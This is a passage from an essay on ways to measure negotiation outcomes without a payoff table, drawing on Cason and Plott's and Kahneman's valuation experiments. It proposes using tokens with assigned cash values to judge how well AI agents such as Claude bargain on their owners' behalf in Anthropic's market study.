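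### Substitutes for a payoff table

Interviews before the bargaining starts are the easiest substitute for a payoff table. Anthropic used them to collect minimum prices as well as asking prices, which gave each seller something like a threshold. But people may answer an interviewer as they would a buyer. Participants who wanted aggressive agents named asking prices about $26 higher on average than others. They may have owned more valuable things or already been bargaining in the interview.

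A paid valuation task gives people a reason to answer honestly. As in Cason and Plott's experiment, owners name their lowest price before the experimenter draws the actual price at random. In a market like Anthropic's, a researcher could settle one item in ten this way and leave the rest to the agents. Owners wouldn't know which items the draw would settle, so a false answer could cost them money. The researcher would also have to hide the answers from the agents, or people would exaggerate to influence the bargaining.

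Suppose the owner of a bike gives $30 as the minimum price, a buyer gives $50 as the maximum, and their agents agree on $38. The seller gains $8 and the buyer $12. If the agents had not agreed, the researcher would know they had missed a gain of $20. These stated prices are nearly as informative as a payoff table if both people understood the task, but many of Cason and Plott's participants did not.

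It is also unclear which value to use for real goods. When Kahneman and colleagues ran a random-price task with mugs, the median seller named $5.75 and the median buyer $2.25. By those figures, two such people are right not to trade. But if the seller's figure is high only because the seller already has the mug, one could argue that they are missing a good trade. An assigned value avoids this problem because the experimenter decides what the token is worth, whoever holds it.

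Random prices are of little use for a planning dispute, and nobody would agree to sell a home at a random price. In such cases, a researcher could ask each party to rank the possible deals, including "no deal", before the talks. In the building-site game, the three parties' rankings would show which deals everyone prefers to no deal and which are Pareto-efficient, because both depend only on the order. The rankings would not measure how much anyone lost by missing a better deal. To encourage honest answers, the researcher could also have each person rank a similar list of smaller outcomes, then sometimes pick two at random and carry out the one ranked higher. With 720 deals, people could rank only a sample.

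Ratings after the talks capture things that other methods miss, such as whether someone felt respected or would deal with the same people again. They are weak evidence of how good the terms were, because people judge a deal against their expectations and the alternatives they know about. A negotiator who never learns that the other side would have accepted a large park may be happy with a small one.

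### Combining assigned and existing values

A study can also use both kinds of value with the same people. In one experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 35 pairs of students first played a simple game, and the winner of each pair received a large bar of Swiss chocolate. The loser received a ticket worth $3 in cash. The winner could redeem the ticket for $5, so both would gain if the winner bought it for any price between $3 and $5. Twenty-nine pairs made the trade. The same pairs then bargained over the chocolate under the same procedure. Because chance had decided who got the chocolate, about 17.5 bars should have changed hands, but only 7 did.

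Most pairs traded the ticket, which shows that they knew how to bargain and were willing to. With the chocolate alone, a researcher could not have ruled out that the students were bad at bargaining. The six pairs that failed to trade the ticket may not have understood, but leaving them out gives 6 chocolate trades where 14.5 would be expected, almost the same proportion as before.

A group negotiation could combine assigned payoffs with players' own preferences in a single deal. Suppose three players negotiate over a score sheet that pays 10 cents a point, and must also decide which of several real charities will receive $50. Before the talks, the researcher privately offers each player choices between complete deals. One player prefers 60 points with their favourite charity to 90 points with another, but prefers the 90 points when the favourite comes with only 40. A win for the favourite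 charity is therefore worth between $3 and $5 to this player. Because the researcher knows the rest of the player's payoffs exactly, they can score any deal for that player to within $2.

The same idea would suit markets run by AI agents. Anthropic could have given each participant a few tokens with private cash values to trade alongside the snowboards and bikes, and let them describe those values to Claude in the interview. It could then have measured exactly how much of the possible gain each model captured, and checked whether the interviewer had passed on the owner's values correctly. If a model did well with tokens but badly with belongings, it probably bargained competently but misunderstood what its owner wanted. Without the tokens, a disappointing sale could be due to either bad bargaining or such a misunderstanding.
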